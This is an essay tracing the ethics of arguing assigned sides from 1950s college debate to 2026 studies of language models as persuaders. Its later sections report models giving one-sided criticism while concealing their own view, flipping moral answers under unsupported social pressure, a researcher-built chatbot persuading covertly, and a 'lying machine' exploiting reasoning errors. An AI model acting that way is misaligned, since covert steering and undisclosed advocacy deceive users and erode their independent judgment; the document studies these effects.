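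Karl Wallace, the president of the Speech Association of America, defended the topic by saying that the members had voted for it. The national committee in charge of topics met in Chicago in late November and unanimously refused to change it. Debaters at Princeton sent telegrams calling the ban an imitation of the Kremlin's methods. Dartmouth's team turned down the naval academy's invitation to debate a different topic, and Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The College* (1954) praised the college's commitment to intellectual freedom.

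On 23 November the broadcaster Edward R. Murrow showed part of a debate between Princeton and Temple universities on national television. Two Princeton students argued for recognition and won, then told viewers that they personally opposed it.

President Eisenhower, a West Point graduate, said that cadets were also students and should be allowed to take part, but Time reported at the end of that week that the ban still stood. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, had upheld it because cadets are part of the armed forces.

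West Point also hosted the national tournament. According to the National Debate Tournament's records, visiting teams debated the recognition of China there from 21 to 23 April 1955, and the University of Alabama beat Wilkes in the final. For the first time since the tournament began, the academy's own team did not compete, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Enters West Point Debate; Academy Team Does Not Compete*.

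Ridgway's reason for refusing was the best of these. A cadet in uniform represents the Army in a way that an ordinary student does not represent a college, so outsiders could mistake his speech for a hint about policy. But most of the critics treated an assigned speech as a statement of belief. Everyone at a tournament knew it wasn't one, but a congressman reading a quotation in a newspaper might not. The Princeton students dealt with this sensibly by telling the television audience what they themselves thought.

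### Whether a speaker should mean it

In 1957 Richard Murphy, who taught speech, published *The Ethics of Debating Both Sides*. He considered debate a form of public speaking and held that a "public statement is a public commitment", a principle Greene and Hicks quote in *Debating Conviction*. He thought a student should study a question, discuss it, decide where he stands and then defend that position. He objected in particular to tournaments that required students to argue both sides.

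Theodore Roosevelt had made a similar complaint in his 1913 autobiography. He wanted colleges to produce young men with strong convictions, not ones who could argue for right or wrong as it suited them.

Nicholas Cripe answered Murphy later in 1957 with *Debating Both Sides in Tournaments Is Ethical*, and George Dell followed in 1958 with *In defense of debating both sides*. Cripe and others regarded a tournament round as an exercise. The audience knows the rules, so nobody takes a debater's speech as a promise or a statement of personal belief. By the 1950s, that audience was often a single expert judge, because tournaments had largely replaced the public debates that once drew crowds.

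Cripe's defence is like Samuel Johnson's answer about lawyers, that everybody knows an advocate is paid to sound warm. It is convincing for the audience in the room, who know the sides were assigned, but it fails when the speech reaches people who don't. Murphy's principle is then a better guide, because those people will hear a commitment whether or not the speaker intended one.

Under Murphy's rule, only students who really favoured recognition could have argued for it in 1954, and doing so would have revealed their views to people like Robeson. Side assignment gave them some cover, much as the cab-rank rule protects a barrister with an unpopular client. Some tournaments used a milder reform, letting colleges enter four debaters, two who always argued for the resolution and two who always argued against it. That arrangement needs equal numbers on each side, which would have been hard to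 find for the China topic if students had chosen freely.

### Conviction about debate itself

In 1966, Dennis Day went further than Cripe. He thought the real danger to democracy came from people with too much conviction, and that the best remedy was to make students argue against their own convictions. He thought this would teach them to state other people's beliefs well and commit them to open debate as a way of making decisions.

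Ronald Walter Greene and Darrin Hicks criticised this idea in *Lost Convictions* (2005) and returned to it in their later chapter. They argue that debating both sides trains students to separate what they say from what they believe, and to move their emotional commitment from particular causes to the procedure of debate. They compare this with how professional analysts claim authority by appearing impartial. Not everyone gets this training, so detachment can become a mark of social class. They also argue that during the Cold War, Americans used free debate as proof of their country's special virtue.

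Greene and Hicks want people to notice that the procedure has values of its own, which some participants may reject, but they do not conclude that debaters should argue only what they believe. They cite Lawrence Grandpre, who objects that in tournament debate black suffering becomes one more reason for or against a proposal, and that white students can use ideas from black radical writers to beat black opponents. Some teams now refuse to defend the resolution and challenge the way debate works instead. The National Debate Tournament's rules still allow a team to lose for straying from the topic.

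In reply, Eric English and his colleagues (2007) point to the McCarthy years, when debaters stood up for free speech, and argue that debating both sides breaks down the habit of dividing people into "us" and "them". Casey Harrigan (2008) also defends the practice, as training in critical thinking that should lead students to sounder convictions. Greene and Hicks think English and his colleagues tell too heroic a story and treat strong conviction as fundamentalism.

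The claim about social class is hard to test, and the comparison with professional analysts does not establish it. Grandpre's more specific objection is that a student whose family has experienced police violence may find it much harder to argue an assigned side about policing than a student who has only read about it, even though both get the same time to speak.

*Defending Switch-Sides Contest Debating*, a post on a debating blog, explains that teams quote Greene and Hicks in rounds to attack switch-side debating, and offers three pieces of evidence that their opponents can use in reply. So the same student may well argue for and against Greene and Hicks's view on different weekends.

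### How an assigned side affects the debater

Murphy, Cripe and Day all discussed students who knowingly say something other than what they believe. Cushing worried that arguing a side would change what students believed. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested this at four British Parliamentary tournaments, in Munich, Rotterdam, Amsterdam and London, the last two held online because of the pandemic. The study covered 19 motions and 473 debaters from 58 countries, who on average were about 21 years old and had more than two years' experience.

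Random assignment made the experiment possible. Politicians and campaigners usually choose their side, so nobody can easily tell whether arguing for it changed their minds. These debaters had no choice, and before they learned their sides the two groups had the same factual beliefs. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed them again after the fifteen minutes of preparation, and once more after the debate but before the results. They measured three things:

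- **Factual beliefs.** Debaters estimated the probability that a statement useful to one side was true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area.
- **Confidence.** They estimated the probability that the side supporting the motion would win most of the other debates on it. This question left out their own debate, so it did not depend on how good they thought they were.
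- **Donations.** They divided up to ten euros between a neutral charity and one whose work favoured one side of the motion.

The first two measures paid a prize, and debaters had the best chance of winning it if they reported what they really believed. This table shows the gap between people assigned to support a motion and people assigned to oppose it:

| | After preparation | After the debate |
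|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence (online tournaments) | 6.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donations, in steps on a nine-step scale | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Across all four tournaments, the gap in confidence after preparation was 5.9 percentage points. The early gaps in factual beliefs and confidence were each about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers varied. The early gap in donations could easily have been due to chance, but the later one was statistically significant.

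Fifteen minutes of preparation was therefore enough to shift people's beliefs, and an hour of hearing the other side did not reliably shift them back. None of the changes during the debate was statistically significant, although the study could have missed a modest one. The debaters had been listening, since the average number of arguments they could list for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5 at the online tournaments.

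Online, Schwardmann and colleagues also randomly set the prize at either 5 or 50 euros. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, but chance could plausibly explain the drop. Larger prizes may reduce overconfidence in an assigned side, but the 50-euro prize did not eliminate it.

The gap in factual beliefs was about 10 points for less experienced debaters and 4 for more experienced ones, but experience made no difference to confidence. Knowing about the effect doesn't seem to prevent it, since the judges, who were experienced debaters, predicted it quite accurately.

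Debaters persuade themselves partly because they look harder for arguments on their own side. After preparing, they could list almost one more argument for it than for the other. This imbalance accounted for 44% of the effect on confidence but only 14% of the effect on factual beliefs. Like Enke's participants, who overlooked the numbers they could not see, the debaters did not allow enough for the arguments they had not looked for. There was also weak evidence that debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their side scored slightly better, so self-persuasion may help people win.

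### Whether role-players stay detached

These results suggest that arguing an assigned side does affect people's beliefs, but only slightly. A gap of seven points means that each group moved by about three and a half points. The two Princeton students could easily have argued for recognition and still opposed it, perhaps a little less firmly. The average effect was about a fifth of what earlier laboratory studies had found, and it varied a lot between motions. On a motion about using private military companies against terrorism, the effect on factual beliefs was more than three times the average, while on some other motions there was almost none.

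Cushing was right that arguing a side can influence a student, but he complained that students would spend half their time on the Communist side, which means they would spend the other half arguing against it. If each assignment pulls a debater towards the assigned side, alternating might roughly cancel the effect. Schwardmann and colleagues could not test this because their debaters argued each motion only once. About 80% of the effect remained when the researchers asked about the facts again on the second day, but nobody knows how long it lasts after that.

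The results also give Day some support. The gap between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters on factual statements fell from 4.6 points before the debates to 1.4 afterwards. Many had been arguing against their own politics. Debate seems to have reduced the disagreements people arrived with, but not those the organisers created by assigning sides.

Donations come closest to a measure of moral attitudes, and they changed least. The experiments are therefore better evidence that being assigned a side changes people's factual beliefs than that it changes their moral views. But an advocate may become unreliable without changing their moral views. Someone assigned to defend a war could keep the same principles and still come to underestimate how many civilians it will kill.

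Cripe's main point still holds, because an audience that knows the speaker was assigned a side is not deceived, even if the speaker's beliefs change. But if a student later says they have come to agree with their side, the assignment may be the reason, just as a lawyer may come to believe in a client's case because they were hired to argue it.

### What the judges decide

Tournaments can match opponents by skill and choose balanced questions, which is hard to do elsewhere. After the first two rounds, the National Debate Tournament pairs teams with similar records, so an expert rarely faces a beginner for long. In court, a rich company may face a tenant with no lawyer. British Parliamentary motion writers also try to choose motions with reasonable arguments on both sides. Equal time suits those questions, but on a lopsided question it can make a weak case seem stronger than it is.

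The larger difference is that debate judges decide who argued better, not what anyone should do. Alabama's victory in 1955, for example, was not evidence for or against recognising China. A team can win with a false claim that its opponents failed to answer, and a judge who thinks a policy would be disastrous may still have to vote for the team that defended it.

Results from many rounds are a little more informative. If organisers assign sides at random and one side wins 70% of the debates, the speakers' skill is an unlikely explanation. That side was probably easier to argue under those rules. But it may have been easier because it was right or because it appealed to the judges, and we can't tell which from the score.

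No one has to live with the outcome of a debate either. If a judge at the National Debate Tournament misses the deadline for a decision, the organisers permanently settle that judge's verdict by tossing a coin. A court that convicts an innocent person or an assembly that starts a foolish war may face the consequences for years, and can sometimes learn from them. Debate judges get no such feedback about the policies they hear defended.

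## AI systems that argue either side of a moral question

Like competitive debaters, language models will usually argue whichever side they are given. In 2026, several research teams measured how persuasive the models are, how long the effects last, and whether the models favor one side when they aren't assigned one.

### A case for whichever side the user wants

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Fifty were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report systematic fraud despite a confidentiality agreement. The researchers first made each model pick an answer, repeating the question six times. In fresh conversations, they then asked it for the strongest good-faith argument for each side.

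Two other language models scored every argument from +4, if it strongly backed the answer the arguing model had picked, to −4, if it strongly backed the other one. Half the difference between the scores for a model's two arguments on a question measures how closely it followed the request, and their average measures how far it leaned toward its own answer. A perfect advocate would get 4 on the first measure and 0 on the second. The six models averaged 3.87 on the first, and their arguments barely leaned toward their own answers.

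So a reader can't tell from the firmness of an argument which answer the model would have picked. The scores measured how strongly a text backed its side, and a text can do that with poor reasons, so they don't show that the two arguments were equally good.

A chatbot's accuracy can also depend on which side it argues. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* describes an experiment that randomly assigned American voters a chatbot arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points towards her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters more than two points towards him. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this research, warn that chatbots gave less reliable facts when supporting right-wing positions.

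### Changing people's moral judgments

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues tested whether a one-sided model can change how people make moral decisions. They set up one version of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to reason from duties and rules, and another to reason from the consequences for everyone's welfare. The 124 participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, each discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two versions and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

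In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring a larger benefit, so duties and consequences pointed in different directions. In the other ten, the benefit was too small to justify the harm on either view. Comparing the two sets gives each person a consequences score, U, and a duties score, D:

U = (share of harms rejected when the benefit is small) − (share rejected when the benefit is large)

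D = (share of harms rejected when the benefit is large) ÷ (1 − U)

For example, someone who rejects nine of the ten harms with small benefits and four of the ten with large benefits has a U of 0.5 and a D of 0.8.

Each group moved towards its model's principles. Just after the conversations, people who had talked to the duty-based version scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on duties than the other group, which puts their average member above roughly 82% of that group. Those who had talked to the consequence-based version scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

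Memory may explain some of the lasting difference. Everyone judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so people could repeat the answers they had reached with the chatbot without having changed their general outlook. Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough to limit this, but new dilemmas would have been a better test.

In Lyu and colleagues' second experiment, 274 Americans discussed the dilemmas and then considered 11 policies that their local government might introduce, including compulsory organ donation, legal euthanasia, firearm restrictions and harsher interrogation of terrorists. The chatbots had not mentioned any of these policies. A control group had judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. The duty-based chatbot raised people's duties scores, and the researchers estimate that this increase made them less willing to vote for any of the 11 policies. The consequence-based chatbot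 had no comparable effect.

Their explanation is that someone who thinks in terms of duties sees a new policy as an act that might be wrong, and sees leaving things alone as safer. People who think in terms of consequences can still disagree about what the consequences will be. The estimate, however, relies on a correlation between duties scores and policy views, and people with high duties scores may differ in other ways. If the finding is right, a chatbot could turn people against both abortion rights and government surveillance without discussing either.

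In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues had ChatGPT argue against each person's initial judgment. The 130 participants, in Japan, judged two well-known cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, they could pull a switch to divert it towards a single person. In the other, they could stop it by pushing a man off a footbridge. After reading ChatGPT's counterargument, 32% reversed their judgment about the switch and 37% about the footbridge.

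People who were less confident at the start, or who found the decision harder, were more likely to adopt ChatGPT's position. General trust in AI made no difference. In the footbridge case, older people with lower scores on cognitive tests were more likely to adopt it.

These figures probably overstate ChatGPT's influence. Participants answered on a six-point scale with no midpoint, so a move from 3 to 4 counted as a reversal. The experiment also had no control group that reconsidered the question without reading a counterargument, and some people in one would surely have changed their minds too. Still, people who began on opposite sides read opposite arguments, so ChatGPT's arguments led at most one group towards the right answer.

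### Against champion debaters

The best comparison between AI systems and skilled human advocates is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more.

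The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a non-political chat did, and the AI systems moved it another 4.6 points beyond that.

Forty-three of the debaters then came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Their results improved by about one point, which could have been chance. The researchers also tested a restricted AI, which had to write messages about as long as the debaters' and take about as long to send them.

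| | Words per message | Seconds per message | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

(An analysis that estimates the AI's effect separately in each experiment puts the debaters' original gap at 6.0 points.)

The restricted AI and the coached debaters differed by 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

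### Why the length limit matters

The unrestricted AI wrote more than five times as many words per message as the debaters. Court and tournament rules would usually forbid this. Athenian courts timed litigants with a water clock, and both sides in a debate get the same speaking time. Conversations with a chatbot have no such limit, and the tie suggests that most of the AI's advantage came from writing more.

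But the restriction changed both length and speed, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Even with the restriction, the AI was as persuasive as a coached champion. Few people can reach that standard, and each can hold only one conversation at a time, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once.

Length seems to help because it leaves room for more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted AI about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of conversations and found that the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%.

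Facts can't be the whole explanation, because coached debaters made only about five checkable claims per conversation and still did as well as the restricted AI, which made twelve. The debaters must have been doing something else well, perhaps choosing better points or responding more closely to the listener.

Listeners could hardly tell when a persuader's facts were wrong. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as closely associated as true ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* describes earlier research that checked nearly half a million chatbot claims and found that arguments packed with information persuaded people most and tended to be less accurate.

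Removing every false claim would still leave the problem of selective evidence. A researcher quoted in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) says that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". A model with room for 37 claims can make a listener think they have heard everything relevant while leaving out the other side entirely.

The contest was about government policies, which aren't purely moral questions. Someone deciding whether to support a policy needs to know what it costs and whether it works, so being given many facts is useful. Whether it is wrong to eat animals also depends partly on facts, such as how much pain a fish can feel, but people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about how much the fish's pain matters. The AI's advantage could be smaller on questions like this. Lyu's and Tamura's experiments show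 that models can change moral judgments, but didn't compare the models with human advocates.

One of Hackenburg's experiments tested something closer to a moral decision. AI systems and professional fundraisers tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by 7 pence, compared with an unrelated chat. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's nor the fundraisers' earlier conversations had a detectable effect on donations.

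### How long the effect lasts

The effects on policy opinions mostly faded too. Five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

This is reassuring about a single conversation, but less so about a decision made right after it. A person who signs a petition or votes that afternoon is still under nearly the full effect. Many people also talk to a chatbot every day, and the experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

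Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied repeated use, although their chatbot argued covertly. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a general-purpose assistant they had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants' chatbots began to argue against a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) with its supporters and for it with its opponents, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

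Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts amount to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw the topic mentioned. When the topic did come up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Writing more would have made the attempt to persuade more obvious, and even this restrained version made people slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

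This comparison probably overstates the advantage of open persuasion. Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately, while many of the covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey. Hackenburg's follow-up suggests that most of the 21 points would have faded within months. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a covert remark in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was 0.099, about three times the overall figure but still much smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

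Rarity does little to protect people who ask for moral advice. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to move a parent into a care home has already raised the subject and wants a long answer.

### What models do when someone asks for advice

Pradhan and colleagues tested this situation with the same 220 questions. Instead of requesting an argument, the user mentioned leaning towards one answer and asked for help thinking the question through. The models had argued either side evenly, but now they favoured the answers they had picked themselves. This preference was more than four times as strong on moral questions as on public policy questions.

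The model's replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of cases when the user leaned away from the model's answer, compared with 16% when the user agreed with it. In 85% of the critical replies, the model never mentioned having a view of its own. Users were getting advocacy that looked like neutral help, much as Athenian jurors heard ordinary litigants deliver speeches written by professionals.

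Policy questions brought out larger differences between the models:

- GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral and Qwen mostly argued for whatever position the user already held.
- Grok 4.6 pushed its own answer more than the others did.
- Claude Sonnet 5 and Meta's Muse Glimmer gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies.

Their similar behaviour could have different causes. When Pradhan and colleagues made the models choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. So Muse had strong preferences that it hadn't stated, while Sonnet's were mostly weak.

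For each of the three models whose internal workings are open to inspection, the researchers also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to detect whether it would agree with the user. Ministral's written answers followed users' political leanings almost perfectly, yet the classifier identified Ministral's own answer with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. When the researchers pushed this internal signal in the opposite direction, the advice reversed in two of the three models. Doing the same while a model was arguing an assigned side changed very little.

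A model told which side to argue thus seems to register its disagreement without acting on it, much as a barrister sets aside a private opinion of the client. The comparison is limited, because the model's "own answer" here is just the option it picks when it has to choose, which may not amount to a belief.

### How easily the answer changes

A lawyer normally keeps a private opinion even when a colleague disapproves of it. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models' answers are similarly stable. They asked nine mostly older models factual and moral questions with two possible answers, then asked again, adding that experts or most people favoured a particular answer but giving no reason for it.

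On factual questions, the models corrected 40% of their wrong answers when the remark pointed to the right one, and gave up 32% of their right answers when it pointed to the wrong one. On moral questions, both figures were 37%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models judging moral questions can't tell helpful pressure from misleading pressure.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because even before any pressure the models matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, pushes towards the benchmark's answer and pushes away from it should succeed at equal rates.

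The experiment still shows that an unsupported remark can change many of a model's moral answers. The share changed ranged from about one in nine for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to almost two in three for GPT-4o mini. Asking the models to reason step by step made them change their answers more often on average. Telling them to judge independently of other people's opinions cut the changes by more than half, but it reduced good and bad changes about equally.

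The person asking can also pressure a model through how they tell the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, rewrote moral dilemmas without changing the events. In some versions the narrator added that they had done nothing wrong, and in others that their friends agreed with them. Kim and Flanigan report that models' verdicts were systematically unstable under many changes of this kind. In a real quarrel, the other party isn't there to give their version, and may be getting a sympathetic verdict from their own chatbot.

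A model can therefore favor one answer without having a settled opinion. Pradhan's models were quite consistent when nobody pressured them. Asked the same question six times, they split evenly between the two answers in only 13 of 1,320 combinations of model and question. But that consistency is little evidence of how they would respond to an objection.

### Who supplies the arguments

In the draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids?*, the philosopher Robin McKenna compares AI systems to sophists because both produce arguments for whoever wants them, whatever the conclusion. He worries most that a few powerful actors could dominate the "marketplace of arguments", his term for the stock of arguments people draw on when they discuss moral and political questions.

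A young Athenian who distrusted one sophist could go to another, and no sophist could teach the whole city. Today only a handful of companies can build the most capable models, and they can produce arguments far faster than universities, newspapers or think tanks. McKenna thinks this would be a problem even if those companies meant well, because their choices would affect which arguments people come across and how often.

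His argument doesn't require AI to be more persuasive than people, and he doubted that it would become much more so. Hackenburg's results make the worry more pressing. Hackenburg and colleagues add that equal access wouldn't remove it, because a supplier could still favour one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Suppliers' models also differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

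Cheap advocacy also helps people who could never have paid for it, such as a tenants' group facing a property company's lawyers. And anyone with enough computing power can run an open model that its original developer no longer controls. These are good reasons to doubt that one company could shut out an argument altogether. But a company could still influence which arguments most people see first, since most people will use a popular assistant and accept its default behaviour.

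### Machines that argue badly on purpose

Clark and Bringsjord (2024), in *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents*, worry about the quality of the reasoning. They define sophistry as argument that is persuasive but logically invalid. One of their examples runs roughly like this:

1. If milder penalties prevent crime, the state should not execute criminals.
2. Milder penalties do not prevent crime.
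3. So the state should execute criminals.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because there could be other reasons against capital punishment, such as the risk of executing an innocent person. But someone who already supports capital punishment may not notice the error.

Around 2010 Clark built a program called the lying machine to exploit people's reasoning mistakes. It kept one record of what was true and another of what its audience believed, and used a psychological theory to predict which invalid steps people would accept. In one experiment, people solved some reasoning problems where intuition gives the right answer and others where it misleads. People working alone scored 22 percentage points lower on the misleading problems than on the others, while the gap was 68 points for people who read the machine's arguments.

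In another experiment, participants saw the machine's argument next to a logically valid argument for the opposite answer. They still tended to prefer the machine's argument and remained confident. Guaranteeing that someone argues the other side doesn't help much when the audience finds that side's correct argument harder to follow.

Clark and Bringsjord think a chatbot is a tool that a human sophist can use, not a sophist itself, because a sophist needs beliefs and intentions and a chatbot only predicts text. Pradhan's experiments complicate this view a little. Pradhan found an internal signal that tracks whether a model agrees and affects what it writes. Whether that signal counts as belief is a philosophical question that the experiments don't settle. The answer makes little difference to a reader, who faces the same argument whether or not the model believes it.

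One proposed remedy is to teach more people formal logic and build machines that flag invalid reasoning. Such a machine would flag the argument about capital punishment. But an advocate could repair the argument by replacing its first premise with "If milder penalties do not prevent crime, the state should execute criminals." The argument would then be valid, and the whole moral dispute would be over whether the new premise is true, which logic can't determine.

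### Rejecting an argument because a machine wrote it

The usual objection to ignoring AI-written moral arguments altogether is that it commits the genetic fallacy, judging a claim by its origin instead of its merits. Yudkowsky makes the same point with his example of the person hired to argue that it is daytime. McKenna agrees that it isn't irrational to be persuaded by a machine's good reasons, because rationality depends on how well people respond to reasons, wherever they got them.

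This reply works best when the reader can check everything the argument needs. Suppose a model argues that someone who condemns cruelty to dogs should also condemn cruelty to pigs, because the two animals suffer in similar ways. A reader can examine the appeal to consistency without knowing who wrote it. But a reader who knows nothing about pigs has to rely on the source for the claim about suffering, and then it is reasonable to ask how reliable the source is. McKenna accepts this too, but adds that people also lie and make mistakes, so a machine's argument deserves less trust only if the machine is less reliable than the human alternative.

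This is harder to apply when an AI makes many claims. Hackenburg's unrestricted AI typically made 37 in a 14-minute conversation, so a listener would need 37 minutes to check them if each took one minute. A listener who won't do that isn't committing a fallacy by staying unconvinced, since they haven't yet examined the argument's merits.

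## Safeguards tried on AI-written argument

Few people will check every claim in a long AI-written argument, so lawmakers, developers, researchers and publishers have tried to protect readers in other ways. They have labelled AI text, written rules for the models, had two models argue against each other, and limited how much one person can submit. The evidence on these measures is uneven, and little of it concerns moral questions.

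### Labels

A label helps only if readers treat the text differently after seeing it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each person read a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. They told some readers that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and showed the rest no label.

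The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on average, on a 100-point scale. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, and about one point less than people who saw the human label. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Readers had noticed the labels, since about 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. Only older readers seemed to react, moving about three points less with the AI label than with the human one.

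The experiment could have missed a small effect of the AI label, but its margin of error makes it unlikely that the label cut persuasion by more than about 1.7 points compared with no label. That is less than a fifth of the messages' own persuasive effect.

Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. Gallegos and colleagues later measured whether people changed their minds. Their result may not conflict with the earlier ones, because people can call a text unpersuasive and still change their minds after reading it.

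Ignoring the label may have been reasonable, since a reader who can check an argument need not care who wrote it. It is more worrying that all three groups moved by roughly ten points after reading only one side. The labels named an author but did not disclose that the author had been assigned a side, or that the same model would have written an equally firm case against the policy. A label that disclosed the assignment might have more effect, but this experiment did not include one.

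The researchers also chose policies on which few people had firm views, so that the messages could change opinions. On a question such as abortion, the messages would probably have changed opinions less, and the label might have had a larger or smaller effect.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some labels compulsory. Under Article 50(4), an organisation that generates text with AI and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is artificial. The duty applies from 2 August 2026, according to *AI Content Disclosure*, a guide from the web agency netzstrategen. A charity that publishes an AI-written case for assisted dying would normally have to label it.

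The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a law published on 24 July 2026, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). The Omnibus postponed some duties, but in December 2026 publishers still have to label the text that Article 50(4) covers. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the delay for AI-generated content concerns Article 50(2), which requires the companies behind AI systems to mark their output so that software can detect it. That delay applies only to systems that were on the market before 2 August.

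A large exemption lets publishers omit the label if a human has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore run an AI-written column unlabelled if an editor has reviewed it and the paper takes responsibility for it. This resembles the rule for court filings, where a lawyer's signature matters more than how the lawyer produced the text.

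But a lobby group's press officer can review a text and take responsibility for it just as a newspaper's editor can, and only the editor has any reason to ask what it leaves out. Some publishers who seem to qualify for the exemption may also find that they don't. *You Talkin’ to Me*, a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that the European Commission's guidelines describe the Article 50 exclusions in much more detail than the Act does.

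Much persuasive writing falls outside the rule. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amended Act, shows that the duties of AI users do not apply to people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, so someone who posts AI-written essays about animal rights as a hobby does not have to label them. The rule also does not cover a chatbot's private replies, because they are not published. Another part of Article 50 requires companies to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, but someone who has opened a chatbot to ask for moral advice already knows that.

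Labelling only some AI-written text can also mislead readers. In 2020 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and his colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the ones without warnings. Readers used to AI labels may likewise assume that an unlabelled column gives its author's own view, even if AI wrote it and an editor only approved it.

### Rules that developers write for their models

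Developers can change what the models write. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents on how their models should behave, and both allow the models to argue a side on request.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets Anthropic's model Claude a stricter standard of honesty than most people keep. Claude should not tell even white lies, or create a false impression by framing true statements selectively. The standard applies to sincere statements, in which Claude speaks for itself. Writing a persuasive essay or arguing a side does not count as lying, because the user asked for it and knows what it is.

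Barristers rely on nearly the same distinction when they argue a case without giving their own opinion of it. The distinction protects the user who asked for the essay, but not people who later read it on a website and take it for somebody's considered view. The ban on selective framing also doesn't apply to persuasive essays, which are selective by design, even though their readers need it most. A model can add a caveat that the essay gives only one side, but the user can easily delete it.

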